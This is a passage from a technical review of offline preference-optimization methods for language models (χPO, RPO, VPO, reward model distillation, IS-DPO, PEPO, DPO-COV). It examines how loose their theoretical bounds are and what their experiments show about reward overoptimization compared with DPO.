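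Liu and colleagues trained RPO on UltraFeedback, which is consistent with their theorem because the theorem allows any data source. But the bound contains the term KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/√n, so the guarantee is weaker when π* resembles the other models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses. If such a policy differs from π_ref by one nat of KL per token over 200 tokens, this term is 0.63 with 100,000 comparisons.

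Cen and colleagues also allow any fixed policy to supply the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) does the same for an objective that includes the KL penalty, and notes that several recent analyses had assumed that the reference model supplied the data. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy for that objective. Because this policy gives some probability to every action the reference model might take, the data must include all of those actions in the situations the best policy reaches.

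Developers commonly start by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the data source. Alternatively, they can have the reference model write new responses and pay for new labels, or use a method such as PEPO, which Barla and colleagues designed for cases where the data source is unknown.

### The size of the constants

If the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, the difference in their rewards, R, is log 19, or about 2.9. The statistical error in χPO's bound scales as e^(2R)/√n, so the number of comparisons n needed for a given accuracy scales as e^(4R), a factor of 19⁴, or about 130,000. RPO's bound implies a similar factor of (1 + e^R)⁴.

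| Best response beats worst | χPO factor | RPO factor | Direct estimate of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81 | 256 | 5 |
| 90% | 6,561 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 95% | 130,321 | 160,000 | 21 |
| 99% | 96 million | 100 million | 101 |

The last column is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. It determines how many direct comparisons between two responses are needed to estimate their reward difference. That number also grows exponentially with R, but only like e^R, so most of the 130,000 probably comes from the proof.

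Even 99% may be too low for a language model, because R has to cover every possible response, including gibberish, and nearly every rater would prefer a good answer to gibberish.

The bound also contains log |Π|, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. A model with one billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, whose logarithm is about 11 billion. The theorem is uninformative by this count for any dataset developers could collect. The effective number of policies is surely much smaller, since fine-tuning explores only a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't include a better count.

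### Representing the right policy and finding it

Each guarantee assumes that the model class contains the right reward function or policy. A large network may nearly satisfy this assumption, but a small error can matter when coverage is poor. If the closest available reward function has a typical error of 0.01 on the reference model's responses, its average error under a policy with a coverage coefficient of 17,000 can be as high as 1.3, more than the whole range of rewards from 0 to 1. A larger class reduces this error but increases log |Π| and can worsen RPO's coverage coefficient.

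χPO's limit V on implicit rewards is harder to defend for long responses. At β = 0.1, a 200-token response whose tokens each become 10% more likely has an implicit reward of about 19 million. The theorem would need V to be at least roughly that large, and V multiplies the error.

The limit also means that every candidate policy has probability ratios of at most about V/β, which might seem to assume the problem away. Huang and colleagues reply that the best policy under their penalty already satisfies the limit with V = 2R, so a developer could in principle discard every policy that violates it without losing the best one. The same argument doesn't work for DPO, because its best policy may need ratios as large as exp(R/β). The reply defends the theorem well, but it doesn't make the limit any easier to enforce on a neural network.

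All four guarantees also assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, which is often wise for plain DPO because the policy at its exact minimum can be terrible. χPO should tolerate some error from stopping early, because its link to pessimism holds even for a badly trained policy. The main effect is a less accurate implicit reward. RPO and VPO seem to depend more on the exact minimum, because their link to pessimism comes from a saddle point that training may not reach.

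### Choosing β

The theorems' formulas for β are of little practical use. With 100,000 comparisons, two candidate policies, V = R = log 19, C^π* = 2, δ = 0.05 and a proportionality constant of 1, χPO's formula gives a β of about 4.6. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.005 in their experiments. With β at 4.6, no response could become more than about 1.7 times as likely as under the reference model. For the same number of comparisons, RPO's theorem sets β to about 0.003. With two candidate reward functions, it sets η to about 0.00007, far below the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues used.

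Developers can't calculate the best β for χPO from the dataset, so in practice they train several models with different values of β, generate responses from each and have a person or another model judge them. This is sensible, but it uses new judgements of new responses, which the offline setting rules out. The same judgements could be used to choose β or a stopping point for DPO, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same amount of tuning.

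### Preferences that don't follow a reward

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response one reward, so the preferences it predicts can't form a cycle. But groups of raters can produce cycles even if each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three responses a > b > c, another third b > c > a, and the rest c > a > b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

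When there is no reward to maximize, Huang and colleagues aim for a minimax winner, meaning a policy whose worst result against any other policy is as good as possible. Their Theorem 7.1 shows that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for this goal. They construct two problems with different preferences. In each, some minimax winner is at most twice as likely as the reference model to give any given response. But for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the average duality gap is at least 1/8 on at least one of the two problems, so some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

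A simpler example shows why covering the winner isn't enough. Suppose raters are evenly split between a and b, and the reference model gives each half the time and never gives c. If c always beats b but loses to a two times out of three, no policy beats always giving a. If the roles of a and b are reversed, no policy beats always giving b. The reference model covers both winners well, but we can't tell which case holds from any number of comparisons between a and b. The safest policy gives c half the time and a and b a quarter each, and in either case some policy beats it 58% of the time. This can't happen under Bradley-Terry, because a tie between a and b means they have equal rewards and do equally well against c.

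Huang and colleagues also give an iterative version of χPO that works under a stronger condition, which they call local coverage. The method fits a model of the preferences, then repeatedly updates the policy to do well against its latest version, applying the mixed penalty in each round. The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. Local coverage requires that, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the strongest opponent does. This is weaker than covering all policies, but it fails in the example above because c is the response that shows that a choice is bad, and the data contain nothing about c.

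Wu and colleagues also prove an offline guarantee for general preferences that doesn't require pessimism when the objective includes the KL penalty. Their coverage coefficient is defined for pairs of policies, which again reflects the need for data on the opponents as well as the winner.

### Labels that are consistently wrong

All the guarantees define the true reward as whatever reward explains the raters' choices, though rDPO allows for random flips in those choices. If raters consistently prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers, the true reward by this definition is higher for confident mistakes, and more data makes the trained model better at producing them.

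Suppose the raters in the three-response example consistently overrate b, perhaps because it is longer. They judge c correctly but choose as if a were worth 0.5 and b were worth 1, when the real values are the other way round. With enough comparisons among all three responses to fit these rewards exactly, β = 0.1 gives the following results.

| Policy | Average reward according to raters | Average true quality |
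|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| χPO | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.50 |

This is overoptimization, because quality falls while the fitted reward rises, but it doesn't contradict χPO's theorem. Pessimism can't correct the error because responses a and b are both common and raters have compared them many times, so the data support the wrong answer with no uncertainty. A stronger penalty would limit the damage only by limiting all learning. The guarantee that a pessimistic method won't end up much worse than the reference model therefore applies to quality as the raters judge it. Finding the error requires other evidence, such as fact-checking the responses.

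### Why the bounds can still be useful

A bound can guide the design of a method even when its constants are too large to be much help in estimating how many comparisons a developer needs. For example, a factor such as e^(4R) doesn't affect the argument for penalizing C^π instead of KL divergence. The impossibility results are also useful because they show when a developer should collect different data instead of looking for a better loss.

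Chen and colleagues prove that a useful quantity, the coverage profile at N, is at most KL/log(N/e), but this bound is loose. With a KL divergence of 5, it is uninformative until N exceeds about 400. In their graph task, coverage was much better than the bound guaranteed, and measuring it directly helped predict which models would do well. Similarly, Huang, Block and colleagues' theory predicts, whatever its constants, that best-of-N sampling gets worse at large N, and they saw this decline on grade-school math problems.

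This defence supports the idea behind a method more than any particular implementation. If developers change the penalty, use responses from other models and choose β by trial and error, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The theorem still suggests that χPO should have its largest advantage over DPO when β is small or training is long, because a policy can then move furthest towards responses that the data barely cover.

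## Did quality fall less in the authors' own experiments?

The groups that proposed χPO, RPO, VPO and reward model distillation each trained language models with their method and found that it did better than DPO. They ran these experiments in 2024 and 2025, on models that are small by today's standards and several generations old. A higher score at the end of training doesn't show that a method resists overoptimization, because the model may just have learned more during training.

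### What a fair test needs

Overoptimization is a fall in quality, so a test has to measure true quality at several points in training. Suppose DPO reaches a win rate of 60% after half an epoch (half a pass through the data) and then drops to 50%, while another method climbs slowly to 55% and stays there. A single measurement at the end would favor the other method and miss that DPO had earlier produced a model better than either final one.

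The DPO baseline also needs good settings. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used DPO to train models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset didn't carry over to another. A baseline that uses settings chosen for a different model or dataset may therefore be weaker than DPO can be. Mahadik and Golebiowski also found that short trial runs greatly reduce the compute needed to find good settings.

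Results also vary from run to run, so a test needs several random seeds. In the χPO experiment, DPO's win rate after one epoch at the standard β had a standard error of 2.1 points over three seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs. Two runs of the same method could easily differ by 5 points.

Finally, the methods should be compared at equal drift from the reference model. A method that drifts less will usually degrade less, but a developer can get the same effect from DPO by raising β or stopping earlier. If two models have drifted equally far and one is better, the improvement comes from the loss, not just from drifting less.

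None of the four experiments meets all of these conditions.

| Method | Measure of quality | Followed over training? | Settings for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Win rate judged by GPT-4o | Yes | Learning rate shared with χPO, two values of β |
| RPO | Win rates and benchmark scores judged by GPT-4 | No | Public recipe |
| VPO | Accuracy on science questions | Yes | Tuned on validation data |
| Reward model distillation | Score from an "oracle" reward model | No | Seven values of β, chosen on validation data |

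### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of a baseline. The table gives the win rate of the last checkpoint for each combination of β and training length, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
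| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO were level at β = 0.05 with one epoch, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO. Between one epoch and four, DPO lost 17.8 points and χPO lost 8.5. The 9.3-point difference has a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be chance, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. At this β, χPO roughly halved the decline but didn't prevent it.

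At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapsed within the first epoch, while χPO's stayed above 50% throughout. Few developers would choose this setting for DPO, so the practical benefit of χPO is protection against a badly chosen β. This helps most when a developer cannot get new judgements, since anyone who can judge new responses would notice the collapse and raise β.

In theory, a smaller β should make overoptimization worse, but χPO's win rate fell over four epochs at β = 0.05 and not at β = 0.005, and it was higher after four epochs at the smaller β. The four-epoch gap is only about two standard errors, so it may be noise. It could also reflect the weaker penalty that most of the χPO runs probably used instead of the full chi-squared penalty.

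χPO and DPO differ less in their best results than in their worst. χPO's highest win rate in the table is 56.5% and DPO's is 55.8%, a difference well within the error. Huang and colleagues also measured win rates every 250 steps during two epochs of training. DPO peaked at around half an epoch and then got worse, while χPO improved smoothly and levelled off during the second epoch. A developer who stopped DPO at its peak might have lost little or nothing compared with χPO. But DPO's results varied a lot between seeds around that peak, so the right stopping point may be hard to find.

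The two methods were not tuned quite equally. Both used the same learning rate and other shared settings, which keeps the comparison simple but doesn't ensure that either had its best learning rate. χPO also had an extra setting, the exponent α, with two values to choose from. Picking the better of two noisy results raises the expected score a little even if the exponent has no effect. This can't account for gaps of 10 points or more, but it could account for the 0.7-point gap at the standard setup.

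#### Equal β is not equal drift

At the same β, χPO's policy had a much lower KL divergence from the reference model than DPO's. Huang and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that the chi-squared penalty works, but it also means that the table compares χPO with a less strongly regularized method.

The four-response example shows how much this can matter. With the wrong fit and β = 0.1, χPO gets a true reward of 0.36 and DPO gets 0.03. χPO's policy has a KL divergence of 0.63 from the reference model, while DPO's has 2.6. Raising DPO's β to 0.27 lowers its divergence to 0.63 and raises its true reward to 0.29. χPO still does better at equal divergence because it moves less probability to the rare bad response, but the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07.

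Something similar may have happened with the summaries. The table includes only the standard β and a value ten times smaller, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have kept its quality over four epochs with a larger β, such as 0.1 or 0.5. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for both methods would test the theory more directly, since the chi-squared penalty should keep its advantage when both policies are equally far from the reference policy.

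The experiment is a limited test of the theory for two other reasons. First, χPO's theorem doesn't cover this setup, because the reference model can't have written the compared summaries. The TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. Second, DPO was the only baseline. Huang and colleagues had proved that DPO+SFT can fail where χPO succeeds, but they didn't test DPO+SFT on summaries. They call their evaluations preliminary. Other groups have since run longer comparisons. Barla and colleagues tested both χPO and DPO+SFT, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested χPO over four epochs on a larger model.

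### RPO on two chat models

Liu and colleagues used larger models and more varied prompts. They followed the public recipes for two chat models with around 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, and trained each with DPO and with RPO. They trained the beta version for one epoch on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.01, and the gemma version for two epochs on a smaller mixture of datasets with β = 0.05. The weight on the supervised term was 0.005 for both models.

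GPT-4 then compared the RPO and DPO models' responses on prompts from the test split. RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% in the beta setup and by 54% to 46% in the gemma setup. For each comparison, Liu and colleagues started with 200 prompts and kept the 150 for which GPT-4 gave a usable verdict.

With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 4 points. The 95% interval is about 48% to 64% for the first result and 46% to 62% for the second, so neither rules out a tie. The pooled win rate is 55% over 300 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% would take roughly 800 comparisons.

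These figures cover only the error from the choice of prompts. They leave out variation between training runs, since Liu and colleagues list a single training seed, 42. If that variation were as large as in the χPO experiment, it alone could produce a gap of this size.

They also tested the models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and the score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to GPT-4's own. The length-controlled version of this score is meant to remove the effect of GPT-4's preference for long answers.

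| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, reference model | 5.09 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Beta, DPO | 7.28 | 17.3 | 21.2 |
| Beta, RPO | 7.38 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Gemma, reference model | 7.27 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

RPO scored higher than DPO every time, but its leads were mostly small compared with DPO's lead over the reference model. In a direct comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, the Gemma version of RPO beat DPO 52.0% of the time, or 51.3% with length control. The standard error with 805 prompts is about 1.8 points. The DPO baseline was reasonable, since it roughly matched or beat the officially released Zephyr models on these benchmarks.

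Nothing in the table looks like overoptimization. GPT-4 preferred DPO's final models to the reference models they started from 77% and 67% of the time. The DPO models may have been even better earlier in training, but the table only includes scores for the finished models.

Liu and colleagues rely on the likelihood of the chosen responses as evidence about overoptimization. It fell substantially during DPO training and stayed notably higher under RPO, which they interpret as RPO reducing overoptimization. But RPO's added term directly rewards a higher likelihood for chosen responses. The result shows that even a weight of 0.005 on this term has a visible effect, but not that quality fell under DPO or that RPO prevented a fall, because this likelihood is an unreliable guide to quality.

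The supervised term may still help in other ways. In a further experiment with the gemma version, Liu and colleagues averaged the supervised loss over the tokens of each response and gave it a weight of 0.2, with β = 0.5. RPO answered 49.9% of grade-school math problems correctly, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference model. It also scored 79.1% on the easy questions from the ARC science benchmark, compared with 75.7% for DPO. The two methods scored about the same on the harder ARC questions and the standard version of a Python programming benchmark. DPO stayed close to the reference model or improved on it in every case, so RPO's gains here came from adding skill rather than preventing a decline. Averaging changes the loss, so the derivation behind RPO doesn't apply exactly to this variant.

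### VPO in simulations and on science questions

VPO's developers first tested it on two small simulated problems in which they knew every reward. In one, a single prompt had ten possible responses, with random rewards between 0 and 1. In the other, there were 50 responses, and the reward was linear in ten features. They compared offline VPO with a learner that fits rewards by maximum likelihood and adds no bias. Averaged over 50 runs, both learners improved with more data, and VPO stayed closer to the best policy throughout.

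This is a clean test of the loss, because the class of rewards is convex and the data come from the reference policy, as the theory requires. But it is a mild test of pessimism. In the first problem, the reference policy was a softmax of random scores between 0 and 1, so each of the ten responses had a probability of at least 4%. No response was rare enough to cause the kind of failure seen in the four-response example. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty also keeps any response from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. The simulations also varied the amount of data, whereas overoptimization happens as training continues on the same data.

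The developers did study continued training in their language model experiment, which used ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC benchmark. For each training question, they paired the correct answer with each of three incorrect ones and always marked the correct one as preferred. They trained Flan-T5-XL and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions. They compared their method with DPO and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards in each pair. They tuned all three methods on validation data.

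VPO had the highest accuracy on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training iterations and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. With this many test questions, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 1.5 points, so question sampling can't explain a large drop. Accuracy is also a better measure of quality than a language model's evaluation, because each question has a known answer.

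The cause of the fall is less clear. The comparisons included every answer option for every training question, so DPO could not move probability to an unseen option. The model could still have moved probability to text outside the options, or learned something from the training questions that misled it on new ones. The second would be closer to ordinary overfitting. DPO is especially prone to that kind of overfitting here because the correct answer wins every comparison.

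The effect of pessimism is also hard to isolate. When VPO uses the chosen responses as its calibration policy, its extra term is supervised training on correct answers. That training could raise question-answering accuracy for reasons unrelated to reward uncertainty. A baseline trained only on the correct answers would have helped separate its effect from that of pessimism.

VPO's developers ran two more experiments with the optimistic online version. In one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model over three rounds, with new responses and AI feedback between rounds. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 22.5% after the first round, compared with 20.5% for iterative DPO. After the third round, VPO scored 22.15% and iterative DPO scored 22.19%. These results concern exploration, so they provide no evidence about the pessimistic version. However, the DPO model kept its gains on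 this benchmark over three rounds when fresh responses were available.

### Reward model distillation on biased data

Fisch and colleagues had the most control over what counted as true quality. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR comparisons, then used it to relabel every pair and to score the trained models. The training labels and final scores therefore came from the same model, rather than from human raters and a separate AI judge. But the oracle is itself a learned model, so a policy could score well and still write summaries that people dislike.

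Fisch and colleagues then made the training data misleading without making any label wrong. In the relabelled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time in pairs with a clear difference in length. They selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. At 20%, a model could easily learn that short summaries are better in general. This resembles poor coverage more than noisy labels, because the problem lies in which comparisons the data include.

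All the policies started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The experiment compared DPO and IPO with pessimistic DPO and three kinds of distillation: from one reward model, from one reward model with the pessimistic penalty, and from the five reward models with different length biases, also with the penalty.

On data without an artificial bias, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on both TL;DR and a dataset of helpful dialogue. On the biased data, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less (p < 0.01). The five-model version was particularly effective when shorter summaries won most of the comparisons.

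This is strong evidence that distillation helps with a misleading length pattern, because Fisch and colleagues tuned DPO by trying seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for each variant and choosing among them using validation data. However, the members of the five-model version differed in exactly the feature that made the data misleading. Designing it that way required knowing in advance that length was the problem, which a developer may not know in practice.

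Pessimistic DPO showed no benefit over the distillation methods. In this experiment, fitting an explicit reward model seems to have mattered more than adding the penalty. The result is also relevant to offline VPO and RPO, which have the same loss as pessimistic DPO when their baseline is the reference model. It doesn't apply directly to the RPO experiments, because their supervised term used chosen responses instead.

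A small simulation shows one situation in which pessimistic DPO behaves better than IPO. Suppose response 3 beats response 2 in the data, and response 2 beats response 1. Adding a comparison in which 3 beats 1 should make the learner more confident that 3 is better than 1. Under IPO, the gap between their scores shrinks by a third, because the loss sets the same target gap for every pair, even when the responses aren't adjacent in the ranking. Fisch and colleagues found that the extra comparison made almost no difference to pessimistic DPO. All three responses appear in the data, so the simulation doesn't test how either method handles unseen ones.

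The main experiment can't show whether quality fell less over time. Training ran for 10,000 steps with 16 examples each, more than five passes through the data and enough for DPO's quality to decline noticeably in other experiments. But Fisch and colleagues used validation data to select a checkpoint from each run. This is good practice and makes the comparison with DPO fairer, but it hides any decline after the selected checkpoint.

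### Which experiments measured degradation?

Only the χPO and VPO experiments measured true quality during training and showed it falling under DPO. The χPO experiment is more informative because it reports the size of the decline over three seeds. It also shows that χPO's own quality had declined by the fourth epoch. The VPO experiment has a more objective measure of quality and a tuned baseline, but its comparisons cover every answer option. Liu and colleagues measured the likelihood of chosen responses and the quality of finished models, while Fisch and colleagues measured the quality of selected models.

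## What have other tests and practical use found?

Most independent evidence on χPO and DPO+SFT comes from groups that used them as baselines for their own methods. These groups had no stake in either baseline, but they also had less reason to tune it carefully.

### Why fixed data weaken DPO's penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to training on responses that the current model didn't write. Let ρ be the log of π/π_ref for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Early in training ρ is small, and the DPO loss is approximately

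log 2 − (β/2) · E[ρ] + (β²/8) · E[ρ²].

The E[ρ] term widens the gap, while the E[ρ²] term limits how far it grows. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of ρ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the loss contains a real KL penalty. If they are sampled from the reference model, the gradient also has a component that lowers the likelihood of both responses in each pair. This component grows as the policy drifts, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

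In the three-response example, the squared term is unaffected by any fall that a and b share. If the data covered every response, such a fall would show up as a gap between those two and whichever response had risen.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the argument on a problem with four responses. With a large β, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. The match worsened quickly as β fell, and for very small β the two gradients could point in opposing directions.

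Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = [ π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ] · [ π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ].

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. If the pairs came from the reference model, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy and requires no new responses. Because a few pairs can have very large weights, the method caps w, which introduces some bias.

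The weight usually shrinks for long responses. If both responses have 200 tokens and each token becomes 1% less likely, w falls to about 0.02. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the model, and they compare this to early stopping. Like early stopping, the weight can't undo harm already done. In the three-response example, once π(a) is 0.5 and π(b) is 0.01, w is about 0.02 and training nearly stops, with π(c) still at 0.49.

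### Quality at equal drift

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts for two epochs, with three values of β and three random seeds. A "gold" reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The baselines included χPO and DPO+SFT. The researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence, a comparison missing from the original χPO experiment.

At β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. The others, including DPO+SFT, did best after training on 30–40% of the data and then got worse as their KL divergence rose. χPO's result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that it tolerates a very small β. DPO+SFT's result is direct evidence that a supervised term doesn't always prevent a decline.

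IS-DPO stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 and kept its quality. In tests of the cap, the best setting reached a win rate of about 92%. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO drifted further than the other methods and still scored higher, so less drift can't fully explain its results. A KL divergence of 30 implies a coverage coefficient of at least 10¹³, so no coverage guarantee explains the good results at that distance.

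The same group trained dialogue models for one epoch at β = 0.05, a more ordinary setting. The first two columns of the table show win rates against the chosen responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The other two show benchmark scores after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Win rate, reward model (%) | Win rate, GPT-4o mini (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
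| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO+SFT | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

DPO+SFT scored below plain DPO in all four columns, and χPO did in three. Some of these gaps are tiny. The GPT-4o mini win rates rest on 256 prompts, so each has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, and the two judges disagree sharply about the length penalty. Still, the table shows no sign that either method improves on DPO in a short run at an ordinary β. Huang and colleagues also found a tie after one epoch at this β.

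### Tests on data from other models

Barla and colleagues compared χPO and DPO+SFT with PEPO on UltraFeedback. PEPO splits the comparisons into two or more equal parts and trains a separate small adapter on each. To generate text, it combines the models so that a response is likely only if all of them give it a reasonable probability. PEPO uses their disagreement instead of an explicit margin of error. With the two 7B models, quality fell when PEPO split the data into more than two parts.

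In Barla and colleagues' tests, plain DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly for every model. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the one with DPO's highest win rate. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. For the other methods, they report the win rate at each one's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO+SFT (%) |
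|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO's 10-point lead over DPO+SFT on Mistral-7B is well outside the error from the choice of prompts, though the errors leave out variation between training runs. On Llama the two are level. Because these scores come from the best epoch, they can't show whether χPO or DPO+SFT degraded less than DPO.

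Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the source of the responses. They argue that the guarantees for χPO and DPO+SFT don't hold on UltraFeedback because models other than the reference model wrote its responses, and that PEPO's lead should narrow when the reference model writes the data. This is right for χPO but less convincing for DPO+SFT, whose theorem requires only that the data cover the baseline, here the chosen responses. Each chosen response is one of two draws from the data source, so no response can be more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in the source. That satisfies the requirement whoever wrote the responses. The missing convexity is a more likely reason for DPO+SFT's guarantee to fail. PEPO's theorem doesn't quite cover the experiment either, because it combines the models over complete responses, while the large runs combined them token by token.

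*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller test of DPO+SFT. The paper's own method, HyPO, is unrelated to the hybrid method of the same name from Song and colleagues. After tuning, the supervised term raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score of an 8B Llama 3 model from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the uncontrolled score stayed at 21.9%. The 1.8-point gain is only slightly larger than the sampling error of one such score.

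Other comparisons are harder to use. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) includes a chi-squared loss among its baselines for a 2.8B Pythia model, but it trains every method with the same β and learning rate, which may suit some losses better than others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses RPO as a baseline but treats overoptimization in DPO as mostly overfitting to the training comparisons. Overfitting may explain the decline in the VPO science experiment, but it doesn't explain failures caused by missing data coverage.

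Many papers don't test these methods. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, cite χPO but compare their method only with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO had a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 48.3%, compared with 32.3% for DPO. That gap is much larger than any gain from a supervised term on this benchmark, even though SimPO has no explicit penalty for drift. The scores are for finished models, so SimPO might still decline in longer training.

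### Combining pessimism with corrections for noise and length

DPO-COV, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, adds three terms to DPO. Let m be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let |y| be a response's length in tokens. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( m + ω(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) + ξ ) + λξ − ηβ log π(y⁺|x),

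where ξ is zero or positive and the loss uses whichever value of ξ makes it smallest. The last term is RPO's supervised term. The term with ω attributes part of a preference for a longer response to its length, so the policy doesn't have to explain it. ξ is an estimate of how far a mistaken label has shifted the comparison.

Solving for ξ shows that each pair gets its DPO weight, capped at λ. The DPO weight is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded preference. Setting λ = 0.7 therefore affects only pairs whose recorded preference has less than a 30% chance under the model. With λ = 0.1, every pair has a weight of 0.1 until the model assigns its recorded preference a 90% chance.

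The guarantee resembles RPO's and also requires a convex class of reward functions. With rewards between 0 and R, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) · √( ‖ξ*‖₁ + 5 log(M/δ) ) / √N,

where G measures how well the N comparisons cover the best policy, M is the size of the reward class as in RPO's theorem, and ‖ξ*‖₁ is the total size of the true label errors. Quality here includes the KL and length penalties. The factor 3 + e^R improves on the (1 + e^R)² in RPO's bound.

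The theorem supports the noise correction less than it appears to. It requires λ to be at least σ(R). But if rewards lie between 0 and R, DPO's weight on a pair can't exceed σ(R), so the cap never applies and ξ is always zero. The theorem does prove that RPO with a length term tolerates a small total amount of label error. For the bound to shrink at nearly the usual rate, that total can grow no faster than log N. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong by a fixed amount, the bound stops shrinking.

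Chen and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on a 7B Zephyr model, using about 7,000 comparisons, β = 0.05 and two epochs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. For the online runs, they added new responses in three rounds and reversed the sign of the pessimistic term, making it optimistic.

| Method | Offline (%) | Offline, 25% of labels flipped (%) | Online (%) |
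|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| DPO | 6.29 | 6.03 | 6.58 |
| Pessimistic or optimistic term only | 5.50 | 5.92 | 6.23 |
| Noise term only | 7.04 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| Length term only | 7.30 | 6.38 | 6.19 |
| All three | 7.61 | 6.50 | 7.87 |

The pessimistic term alone did worse than plain DPO in both offline tests, and the optimistic term alone did worse online. The offline result matters because the test resembles Liu and colleagues' gemma experiment, with the same η of 0.005 and the same β, which found almost no difference between RPO and DPO on this benchmark. On five math and science test sets, the pessimistic term beat DPO on one, and the combination of all three terms beat DPO on four.

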